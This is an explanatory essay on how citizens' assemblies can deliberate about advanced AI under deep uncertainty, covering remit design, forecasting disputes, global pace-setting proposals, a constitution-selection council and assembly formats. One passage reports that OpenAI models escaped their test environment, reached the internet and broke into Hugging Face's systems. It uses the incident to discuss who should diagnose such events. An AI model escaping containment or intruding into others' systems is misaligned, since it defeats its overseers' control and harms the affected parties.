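# How citizens' assemblies can deliberate on advanced AI under deep uncertainty

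## Citizens' assemblies, advanced AI and deep uncertainty

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. The commissioning body, which convenes the assembly and receives its recommendations, is usually a government or a parliament, and sometimes a company or a charity. By October 2023, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted 733 assemblies and similar processes, going back to 1986. That count appears in the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method. Assemblies have covered subjects from town planning to same-sex marriage and abortion.

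Advanced AI is an awkward addition to that list. The term covers AI at least as capable as the best systems of the day, including systems that could match or exceed human experts across most fields. Assembly members have to make recommendations about systems that don't exist yet, and the people building those systems disagree about when they will arrive and what they will change. In an assembly on abortion, by contrast, a doctor can tell members what the procedure involves, even though they may disagree bitterly about what is right.

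### From the letters to the vote

Suppose a city council cannot decide whether to close its centre to cars, and sets up a citizens' assembly in the usual way. The council writes a remit, which is the question for the assembly and the limits on its answer: how should the city halve traffic in the centre within five years, without raising local taxes? It posts letters to 10,000 randomly chosen households. Perhaps 400 people volunteer, and they are older and better educated than the city as a whole, so the organisers draw 50 of them by a lottery that corrects for such traits. The council pays the members for their time, and they meet over four weekends.

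The first phase is learning. Engineers, shopkeepers, bus drivers and disabled residents each make their case, and the members question them and ask for further witnesses. In the second phase, discussion, members sit at tables of seven or eight, with a facilitator who keeps the talkative from taking over. They work out what they care about and draft proposals. In the last phase, decision, the whole assembly edits the drafts and votes on each one by secret ballot. Say 41 of the 50 members back closing the centre on weekdays, and only 22 back a charge on deliveries. Both results go to the council with the members' reasons, and the council replies in public. The phases overlap, since a table that gets stuck while drafting may well call a witness back, but the order matters because a vote before the learning phase would be little more than a poll.

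An opinion poll asks perhaps a thousand people, who never meet, what they think now, given what they already know. A deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, comes closer to an assembly. A random sample fills in a questionnaire, spends a weekend or so with briefing papers, experts and small-group discussion, and then fills in the same questionnaire again. This measures how their opinions changed. The participants write nothing together, so the results cannot contain a proposal that the questionnaire left out. That is a serious limitation on a subject where many of the useful proposals may not exist yet. A citizens' jury is essentially a small assembly, often of a dozen to two dozen people. DemocracyNext treats "jury", "panel" and "council" as names for the same thing, with the choice of name depending on its size and the country.

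Unlike a citizens' assembly, a stakeholder meeting isn't meant to resemble the population. People attend because they speak for a hospital, a bank or a campaign, and their authority comes from what they know and whom they answer to.

The University of Edinburgh's Data and AI Exchange, held on 26 March 2026, shows how easily a stakeholder event can be confused with a citizens' assembly. The university called it a "stakeholder assembly", and it used many of an assembly's methods. It brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public for one day. Experts opened each of three sessions, on infrastructure, adoption and ethics. Participants then moved to thirteen tables with student facilitators. Each table discussed its own open-ended prompt, first in pairs and then as a group, and wrote three policy actions on cards. The facilitators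 put the cards on a wall, grouped them and marked the duplicates to show where agreement was strongest.

The method described in the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) included no lottery and no vote. The university wrote the 16 recommendations itself, "shaped by" the discussions, and warns readers not to take them as a verbatim record. One recommendation is a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with the university as its institutional partner. The university's announcement, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, defines a citizens' assembly as members of the public selected by random sampling to reflect the population, a definition the Exchange did not meet.

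It was a well-organised stakeholder meeting, and its results should carry the weight of one. Several tables independently called for the standing assembly, which is decent evidence that the idea appeals to people who work in and around Scottish public services, but hardly any evidence of what a cross-section of Scots would conclude after the same day. Because there was no vote, nobody can tell whether a given recommendation had 90 supporters or 30.

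### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists follow the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk from uncertainty, two words that people often use interchangeably. Risk applies when people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with a roulette wheel or, roughly, the house fires in an insurer's records. When people can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities, decision theorists call it uncertainty.

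Deep uncertainty is worse than either. The standard definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-range policy for the American research institute RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

1. the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another;
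2. the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The original definition joins its items with "and/or", so any one of them is enough to make uncertainty deep. Disagreement counts as much as ignorance, so whoever has to decide still faces deep uncertainty when every expert is certain but they disagree with each other.

Later work has kept the core of the definition and changed some details. The current wording in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "experts or stakeholders" instead of analysts and parties to a decision. Some formulations add uncertainty about which actions will be available. Helgeson (2018) pointed out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that the field's applied methods focus more than standard decision theory does on how people structure a decision before they calculate anything.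 In an assembly, much of that structuring happens in the remit.

The definition is easier to remember next to the textbook method for choosing a policy, because each item knocks out one of its ingredients. To score an action *a*, list the possible futures *s*. Use a model *f* to work out what the action would lead to in each future, put a value *v* on that result, weight it by the probability *p* of that future, and add everything up:

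score(a) = Σ p(s) · v(f(a, s)), summed over all futures s

The preferred action is the one with the highest score. Under risk, *f*, *p* and *v* are all available, but under deep uncertainty at least one of them is missing or in dispute. The sum still produces a number that looks reliable, whatever values people put in. Lempert and colleagues add that people can see which assumptions favour which policies, so opposing sides will tend to pick the probabilities that suit them.

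Lempert and colleagues accept that, even under deep uncertainty, evidence can settle some quantities well enough to convince any reasonable person, while other questions, such as whether new technology will make it cheap to cut greenhouse gas emissions, stay open.

### What is uncertain about advanced AI

It helps to separate uncertainty about timelines, capabilities, effects and values, because different evidence is relevant to each and an assembly can respond to each differently.

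A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported that Legg had raised the figure from 50% amid a run of scientific results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* had described Legg as still "comfortable" with 50% ten weeks earlier. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before it. Erdil gave this estimate in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research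 itself will be fully automated in 2027.

These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Legg's minimal version of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which includes feats like developing new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, Legg said in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Counting from 2028, that means roughly 2031 to 2034, which is a good deal closer to Erdil's 2040. Anyone briefing an assembly should check which capabilities each forecast covers before reporting that experts are a decade apart.

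The rest of the spread reflects real disagreement between rival models. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that about ten years of progress happens in six months, without any additional chips. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Their disagreement meets the first two items of the definition, because they differ on how AI progress works and therefore on the probabilities.

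The average of Kokotajlo's and Erdil's numbers, about 35%, describes a future neither of them expects. This makes their disagreement hard to treat as ordinary uncertainty, even though Patel records them agreeing that the numbers are not hugely far apart. A policy may have a year or so to take effect if Kokotajlo is right, and probably more than ten years if Erdil is. A plan timed for the early 2030s could easily miss in both cases.

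The estimates also change. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and two to three years away by October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take the technology seriously. This is a mild case of what Lempert and colleagues warned about, though it doesn't prove that his estimate is insincere.

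Uncertainty about capabilities concerns what AI systems will be able to do, and past forecasts of this can be checked. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), superforecasters (people with the best record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was a bolder forecast than most. Models reached 94% by September. The least accurate forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a famous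 open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one such problem.

Todd attributes part of the error to having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In mathematics, the gap turned out to be small. Forecasters can therefore be wrong about which abilities will arrive together, as well as when. Hassabis still lists memory and learning from new experience among the unsolved problems, and no one can say whether progress on these will be as fast as it was in mathematics.

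The errors in this record all come from a year and a half in which progress ran faster than its earlier trend. They are therefore not independent of each other, and are weak evidence that experts will always be too slow. The longer record is not reassuring either. Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report, the best-known timeline of 2020, estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and how quickly that power was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with getting the premises impressively right but judges the headline date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. That verdict rests on newer forecasts, since human-level AI has not yet arrived.

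The record on AI's effects points the other way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, predicted that computers would replace radiologists at reading scans within five years. Hinton was broadly right about where the technology was going. By his count, regulators in the United States have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, but the number of radiologists is still expected to grow. In a 2026 interview quoted in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), from the opinion site Townhall, Hinton said he was wrong because cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and because he had taken one former student, who only read scans, as the model for the whole profession. Ignorance about effects is as bad a basis for leaving AI alone as for regulating it, so the episode hardly supports Townhall's conclusion that legislators should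 hold back.

Todd found the same split. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, but they badly underestimated what the systems could do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a model that would explain this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because much besides capability decides whether people can put a system to use. He holds to that even while taking self-improving AI seriously. He calls the wider framework, which treats AI as a normal technology, correct unless and until there is a break in the trend, and gives self-improving AI as an example of such a break. The dispute about effects therefore depends partly on the unresolved question of the feedback loop, which divides Erdil and Kokotajlo.

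Better forecasting would not help much with values, the third item of the definition. Even if engineers built a superintelligent AI that reliably cared about people, people would still have to decide whether to let it run things. The commentator Zvi, in *AI #197*, rejects this "handoverism" outright but finds that, once such a system exists, every known alternative looks worse in some way. Smaller disputes also involve values. At the Edinburgh exchange, some participants doubted that companies should have any access to patients' health data, others discussed the terms on which they might, and the session reached no firm conclusion. An expert can tell an assembly what each choice would probably lead to, but has no special standing to decide how much privacy a medical discovery is worth. A group that resembles the population has a rather good claim to be heard on that question.

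### When the forecast fails

Lempert and colleagues observe that advice tuned to a set of assumptions about the future is reliable only if all of them turn out to be correct. Suppose a citizens' assembly had met in 2016, heard Hinton's prediction and recommended that medical schools cut their training places in radiology. Hospitals would now be short of radiologists. Suppose another had met early in 2025, heard that AI researchers expected no great mathematical discoveries from AI until the 2050s, and advised universities to leave the training of mathematicians unchanged for twenty years. That advice would have been out of date in less than two years. Both assemblies could have reasoned well from what they heard. A general lean towards caution or urgency would not have protected them both, because the first forecast overestimated the pace of change and the second underestimated it.

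The damage can spread beyond the one recommendation. In the abstract of a later paper, reproduced by The Living Library, Lempert argues that experts who bring predictions into policy debates under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. An assembly usually has no power to enact its recommendations, so its influence depends mostly on trust. A commissioning body that wants to shelve an unwelcome report could cite a failed forecast as a reason to do so.

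Lempert and colleagues propose asking which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. The radiology assembly could have asked the health service to review the number of training places every two years, based on how many scans were waiting to be read. That advice would have been sound whether or not Hinton was right.

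## Deciding what to ask the assembly

The radiology assembly could have given that better advice only if its remit allowed it. If the health service had asked how many radiologists to train by 2021, a recommendation to hold a review every two years would not have answered the question. The commissioning body usually writes the remit before it invites any members, so members who find the question unhelpful on their second weekend can do little about it.

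### Four jobs an assembly could do

Governing AI involves several jobs that need different skills. In the post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, Xiyue (2026) distinguishes four: stating values and acceptable risk, setting limits in advance on emergency action, diagnosing a technical incident, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Xiyue argues that assemblies suit all of these except diagnosis.

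In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

Before the break-in, an assembly could have discussed how much risk of such an escape people would accept in return for more capable AI. Xiyue's precedent for this is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while arguing about who should bear the burden. The question depends on values, so it suits ordinary people. But if nobody can say whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, a regulator can't enforce a recommendation to keep it below 1 in 10,000. Members would do better to describe acceptable risk through things an inspector can observe, such as whether a company tests hacking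 abilities on machines that can reach the internet.

An emergency leaves no time for an assembly to meet over four weekends. An official may have to decide within hours whether to order a company to switch off a model that hospitals rely on. An assembly that met beforehand could recommend who may give that order and how long it lasts before parliament has to renew it. Nobody can list every emergency in advance, so limits on emergency powers will probably stay useful longer than plans for specific emergencies.

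Diagnosis means finding out how the models got out. Xiyue gives three reasons not to give this work to an assembly: incidents need fast analysis, the work requires specialised knowledge, and sharing the details could be dangerous.

Time is the weakest of these reasons. Vergne argues in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that panels chosen by lottery can reconvene very quickly. Many investigations are also slow; an air-crash inquiry can easily take a year. Engineers have to handle the first hours, but an assembly could in principle join the slower work that follows. The need for expertise does rule an assembly out. When two engineers disagree about which fault let the models escape, members have no clash of values to weigh, and a majority vote doesn't make either engineer right.

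The point about sensitive information is sound, but it creates a problem for Xiyue's own scheme. An account detailed enough to explain the break-in might help somebody repeat it, but members need much of that detail to judge whether OpenAI acted properly, because they have to know what its staff knew and when. Technical investigators could write the diagnosis and give the assembly a version without the dangerous parts, though whoever makes the cuts would then have some power over the verdict. The remit should therefore name the investigators, keep them independent of the institution under review and let members ask for more information. With these safeguards, Xiyue's division of labour seems right.

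### What makes a good question

A good question involves a trade-off, so that members have to give something up. "How can we make AI safe?" doesn't, because nobody is against safety. Taiwan's 2024 assembly on deepfake scam adverts did face a trade-off, because the government wanted to stop the fraud without censoring the internet. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, recalls telling the public, "I really don't know what is proportionate". Such uncertainty is a good sign in a commissioning body, because a minister who already knows the answer wants an endorsement.

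Somebody also needs the power to act on the assembly's answer. In Taiwan the government had the power to regulate the adverts, and by Tang's account it passed a law doing so two months after the assembly. Tang also cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025, though the law may not account for all of that fall.

The question should be more open than a yes or no but narrower than "what about AI?". A yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what members learn, including the conditions under which those who said no would have said yes. If the question is "what about AI?", members at one table discuss jobs while those at another discuss autonomous weapons, and the assembly ends up with a list of vague hopes. Taiwan's digital ministry held separate assemblies on information integrity and AI in the public sector, and Tang reports that the government now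 does this for every category of AI risk.

Finally, the question shouldn't assume a timeline. Asking "How should we prepare for human-level AI in 2030?" would make 50 people accept a forecast before they have heard any witnesses. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) advises legislators to aim at outcomes they want to achieve or prevent, rather than at features of today's models such as their number of parameters (the adjustable values inside them). His advice works equally well for an assembly's remit. For example, a question about systems that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves makes sense whether those systems arrive early or late.

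### Rewriting "Should AI be regulated?"

Whether the government should regulate AI fails nearly every test of a good question for an assembly, and polls have already answered it. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that they agree on little about how to do it or whom to trust with it. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) likewise calls the kind of regulation, and who should do the regulating, an open question that polls can do only so much to settle. An assembly should start with how to regulate AI and who should do it.

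Suppose a national government is drafting a bill on the release of new AI systems and wants an assembly's advice.

1. Remove the yes or no. "How should the government regulate AI?" is an improvement, but "AI" is still far too broad. In a Japanese television interview, Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, compared AI tools to means of transport, which run from bicycles to rockets.
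2. Pick a decision that the government controls. "What should a company have to show before it releases a new AI system?" gives the people drafting the bill something they can use.
3. Put in the price. Add "and how much delay to useful systems is that worth?" Otherwise members can ask for every check anyone can think of.
4. Take out the forecast. If an official has slipped in "before human-level AI arrives in 2030", delete the date and describe the systems by what they could do.
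5. Set the limits, and leave room for the answer "nothing new".

The result might read:

> What, if anything, should a company have to show before it releases an AI system that could cause deaths on a large scale or escape its developer's control? Who should check, and how much delay to useful systems would be acceptable? Parliament must be able to enact the recommendations without other countries' agreement.

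The question isn't perfectly neutral. A company might complain that it mentions mass death before any benefit, and a campaigner that "useful systems" is advertising. It would be sensible to show the draft to both before the letters go out.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk backed the call too. Eleven days later the political theorist Hélène Landemore joined Tang in proposing that a global citizens' assembly help set that pace. Their argument, in Landemore and Tang (2026), *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes roughly like this:

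1. There are two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. The second gives people in the first their best excuse: if we slow down, China wins.
2. Both races are stag hunts. In a parable of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. The stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Nobody prefers the hare. Hunters settle for it when they stop trusting the others.
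3. The racers therefore need assurance that the others will hold back, and nobody has to force them.
4. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes.
5. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit can help with verification. They can't reassure a rival, because the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds.
6. An assembly that represents humanity's diversity, and is independent of companies and governments, could be the credible witness.

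The fifth premise looks strong. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, in The Business Times, reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when to treat a model with caution, then moved them under competitive pressure.

The second is the weakest, and the rest depends on it. What makes a race a stag hunt is the order in which each side ranks the outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks them, from best to worst: neither side races, only you race, both race, only your rival races. With some invented numbers, your payoffs could be:

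| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that your rival paces. Pacing is then worth 4*q* to you on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Pacing is the better choice when *q* is above two-thirds, so a witness who raises your confidence from a half to three-quarters changes your decision, which is what Landemore and Tang want. But if you value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, you are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 3*q* + 2, which is more than 4*q* however much you trust your rival, so no witness can change your decision by raising that trust.

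*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China shouldn't prefer the hare, because there is a real chance that building superintelligence leads to war, an uncontrolled AI or political upheaval at home. But governments act on what they believe, and some don't seem to believe this. The day after Amodei's essay, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). A day later he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). These remarks suggest that he prefers the hare. They could also be bargaining, and a president's public statements are poor evidence of how a government would act once a deal was available.

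Amodei's position fits the stag hunt better. He would slow American companies only as far as their lead over China allows, like a hunter who wants to cooperate but doubts that the others will. But he also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and China's state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Any witness would find it hard to persuade Beijing that the proposal is about safety.

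In formal models, the stag hunt is one possibility among several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race or pause, and finds four kinds of situation. In the first, both pause without needing any trust. In the second, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The third is the stag hunt. In the fourth, which is most common when the two are nearly level, both race because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern with two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible once capability gets ahead of safety. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk only pacing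 is.

Assurance therefore matters most when leaders think the risk is moderate. If they think it is low, they will race however credible the witness is, and if they think it is high enough, they will hold back anyway. Experts can't agree on how large the risk is, so nobody knows whether it falls in that middle range. An assembly might do more good by changing what leaders believe their publics will tolerate. Roussel and colleagues argue that people already see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful, and that this makes a mutual pause more likely.

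Even in a true stag hunt, ordinary members couldn't do all the checking on whether companies had slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities until release, which supports the demand for verification. But checking what a company has on its servers is technical work, much like diagnosing an incident. Members could decide how much delay safety is worth, and later use inspectors' reports to review whether companies kept their promises. They would also need to know what is supposed to slow down, because a question about "pace" alone is almost as vague as "what about AI?". In the Japanese interview, for example, Tang wanted translation tools to keep accelerating, but wanted the computing power meant for poorly understood systems to go to safe uses instead.

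Landemore worried in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that there might not be time for an in-person global assembly, and proposed a three-tier consultation.

### A council to choose AI constitutions

Frazier's proposal is smaller and has a much clearer way to gain influence. AI companies train their models on documents, often called constitutions, that set out the values and rules a model should follow. No public body has a formal say in them. Frazier wants a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans to choose three constitutions, and the federal government to buy only models trained to follow one of them.

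Members would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would select constitutions rather than draft them. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gather at least 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would test how models behave under each constitution but have no vote. The choices would stand for two years, but if AI advanced enough to make a chosen constitution inadequate, CAISI could recall the council early and suggest amendments. A company could opt out by giving up federal contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standard.

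This is a good remit because the government decides what it buys, the candidates would embody different values, and the early recall means that nobody has to guess when AI will improve. Its weakness is that the council would approve three constitutions. Companies could choose among them, so the least demanding one would in practice set the standard, and the council would have to judge its third choice as strictly as its first. The council would also have no say over how fast companies develop AI, which is the whole subject of the Landemore and Tang proposal.

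The obvious objection to letting a hundred people choose the documents that shape the most powerful AI systems is that they lack the competence. Most of them have never trained a model, so they wouldn't spot a sentence in a constitution that looks harmless but might have odd effects in training.

The design partly addresses this objection. Members don't have to predict how a sentence would affect a model's behaviour, because CAISI would test that and tell them. They decide which of the resulting behaviours they want, such as whether a model should refuse a risky medical question or answer it with a warning. The three-month briefing is also long for a citizens' assembly.

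Advocates also have a favourite precedent in the 1976 decision by Cambridge, Massachusetts, on whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different species. The city set up a review board whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under safeguards very similar to those scientists had recommended at the Asilomar conference the year before. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits the clear rules with helping to make the city a centre of biotechnology.

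Cambridge is an encouraging example, but it is only one, and the city appointed the board instead of drawing lots. The board's conclusions closely matched the scientists' advice, which could mean that lay people reached a sound judgement or that they mostly adopted one that was already available. AI has no such agreed set of safeguards to adopt. The case for Frazier's council should also draw on the broader evidence about how lay people handle unfamiliar technology.

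The objection is stronger when applied to the people who brief the council. Government and industry experts would compile the training materials, CAISI would vet them, and members would have few ways to notice what was missing.

### Local, national or global

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a global technology does not need a global assembly, mainly because no public authority "with teeth" exists at that level. Their cautionary example is the global citizens' assembly on climate, whose 2022 declaration contained seven one-sentence statements, including a call for all governments and people to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. Verhulst and Chwalisz find it hard to point to any concrete result beyond a worthwhile experience for those involved.

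They argue that people know their own hospitals and schools, and find it easier to trust a process they can watch. Local people can also give or withhold a "social licence", meaning their informal consent, and a new system may meet resistance without it. One of the suggested questions is about the rules for AI in healthcare, and another is about the use of generative AI by students and teachers.

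Reema Patel and Rich Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, also start from who holds power but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a handful of companies and states shape AI globally, while national regulation mostly responds to harms after they happen. Both pairs are arguing for the kind of assembly they work on. Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, and Patel directs a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that Wilson is helping to set up. Each pair is also partly right, because a town can decide how its schools use a chatbot but not what the next chatbot will be able to do. A global assembly can discuss what future chatbots should be able to do, but it has nobody to give its recommendations to.

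Vergne counts ten European Citizens' Panels, with around 2,000 randomly selected people from across the EU, so distance and language aren't the main obstacle to holding an assembly across countries. Verhulst and Chwalisz favour EU-wide assemblies on AI because the European Commission can propose a law based on an assembly's answer.

For advanced AI, a national (or EU) remit is usually the best default. National governments can license systems, set emergency powers and choose which systems they buy, and even a country with no leading AI company can do most of that. Frazier's council could influence models used all over the world without any other country's permission, though whether an unelected body should have that influence is a separate question. Local remits suit decisions about where and how to use AI, and a city can reverse a bad decision fairly easily. A global assembly is best suited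 to stating values and acceptable levels of risk, provided that named governments or companies have promised beforehand to respond. A commissioning body can check its choice of level by asking which office would sign the order if all the assembly's recommendations were accepted.

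## Choosing the format and the members

Once a commissioning body has settled on a question, it still has to decide how many people to bring together and for how long. A long process is a bigger drawback than usual on this subject because forecasts can change quickly. The average citizens' assembly meets for nine days over 17 weeks, according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*, which draws on the OECD's 2023 data. Shane Legg's estimate of the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 rose from 50% to 65% in about ten weeks of 2026, so a forecast presented at the first meeting of an average-length assembly could easily be out of date by the last vote.

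### Five formats

| Format | People | Time | Cost | Do participants draft proposals together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person assembly | 85 | 9 days over 17 weeks | £758,000 | Yes |
| Citizens' jury | 46 | 5 days over 9 weeks | £84,000 | Yes |
| Online deliberative poll | 1,000 to 6,500 | A weekend or so | No venue or travel, but still recruitment | No |
| Ten linked local juries | 460 | 9 weeks, plus merging the results | £840,000, plus merging the results | Only within each jury |
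| Interviews by AI | 80,000 | 1 week | No venue, travel or facilitators | No |

The assembly figures are averages of 89 cases and the jury figures are averages of 231, though fewer organisers reported their costs. The figures for linked juries are those for one jury multiplied by ten. The sizes for online polls come from Landemore's description of forums that Meta ran between 2022 and 2024. The interview figures come from a single exercise by Anthropic.

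Costs vary with the level of government. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny puts a full assembly for a British local authority at around £100,000. Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 people. Ireland's national assemblies have cost more. Mc Donagh's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* reports €1.6 million for the 2023 assembly on drug use, which met six times, and over €1.5 million for an earlier 99-member assembly on gender equality. A country planning an assembly on AI should budget with the Irish figures in mind.

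Paying the members is a small part of an assembly's cost. For a local assembly of about 50 people and 32 hours, Involve's *Frequently asked questions* puts the cost of invitations, selection and a payment of about £75 a day to each member at £20,000 to £30,000. Boulder, Colorado, pays each member $1,000 and covers childcare, translation and transport, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*. A commissioning body that cuts this support saves little money and loses the people who can least afford to attend.

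The longer format gives members time to go deeper. Over nine days, they can call a witness nobody had thought of, or throw out a draft and start again. A jury's five days are enough for one contained decision, such as whether a hospital may share patient records with an AI company, but probably too few for the three-part question in the last section about releasing dangerous systems.

An online deliberative poll can reach far more people than an assembly, but its questionnaire fixes the options in advance. It would work well after an assembly. The organisers could give a thousand new people the assembly's proposals and a weekend with the same evidence, then see whether they agree. If they don't, the assembly's members may have been unusual.

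Linked local dialogues put the same question to groups in many places at once, and people can take part in their own language without travelling far. But the results are hard to merge, and whoever writes the summary has more influence than any member. If seven towns want the government to license AI systems and three want it to ban them, a summary reporting "strong support for regulation" is accurate but nearly useless because it omits their disagreement.

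For a national question about advanced AI, the best choice seems to be an in-person assembly of about 100 people over three or four weekends, spaced closer together than usual. This is feasible even across borders. The European Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU’s long-term budget* describes a panel of 150 people from all 27 member states that met over three weekends between March and May 2025. Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* describes Belgium's 2024 panel on AI, in which 60 people also met over three weekends. A tighter timetable leaves organisers less time to find the witnesses members ask for, so they should have a long list of possible witnesses ready.

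### Interviews by AI

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts, assigning each person's main hope to a single category, and picked out quotations for staff to review.

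The follow-up questions revealed goals that a tick-box poll would not have picked up as easily. Many people began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted to spend more time with their families.

But everyone interviewed already used Claude. The participants also never heard one another, so nobody who praised an AI system had to answer someone who would lose a job to it. The main question asked what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", which removes the trade-off that makes a question worth giving to an assembly.

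A second study by the same company, Anthropic (2026), shows how much that last point matters. It surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, through the polling firm YouGov. About 6% used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They were more likely than other Americans to be young, male, urban and college-educated, and they worried less about every harm listed in the survey. Among people who used AI daily at work, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it at work.

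Among the heaviest AI users, 74% wanted the government involved in AI, close to the 71% of all Americans, and the two groups had nearly identical views on particular areas of regulation. But the heaviest users were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Consulting only users could therefore show fairly accurately whether the public wants regulation, but seriously misrepresent how fast it wants AI to develop.

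### Landemore's three tiers

Proposals for involving the whole world in decisions about AI predate these tools. In 2024 Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out five options after a series of interviews and workshops:

- citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly on AI;
- a series of dialogues spread across the world;
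- a "collective intelligence" process, which uses technology to gather and combine many people's views;
- adding AI to the agenda of assemblies that are meeting anyway.

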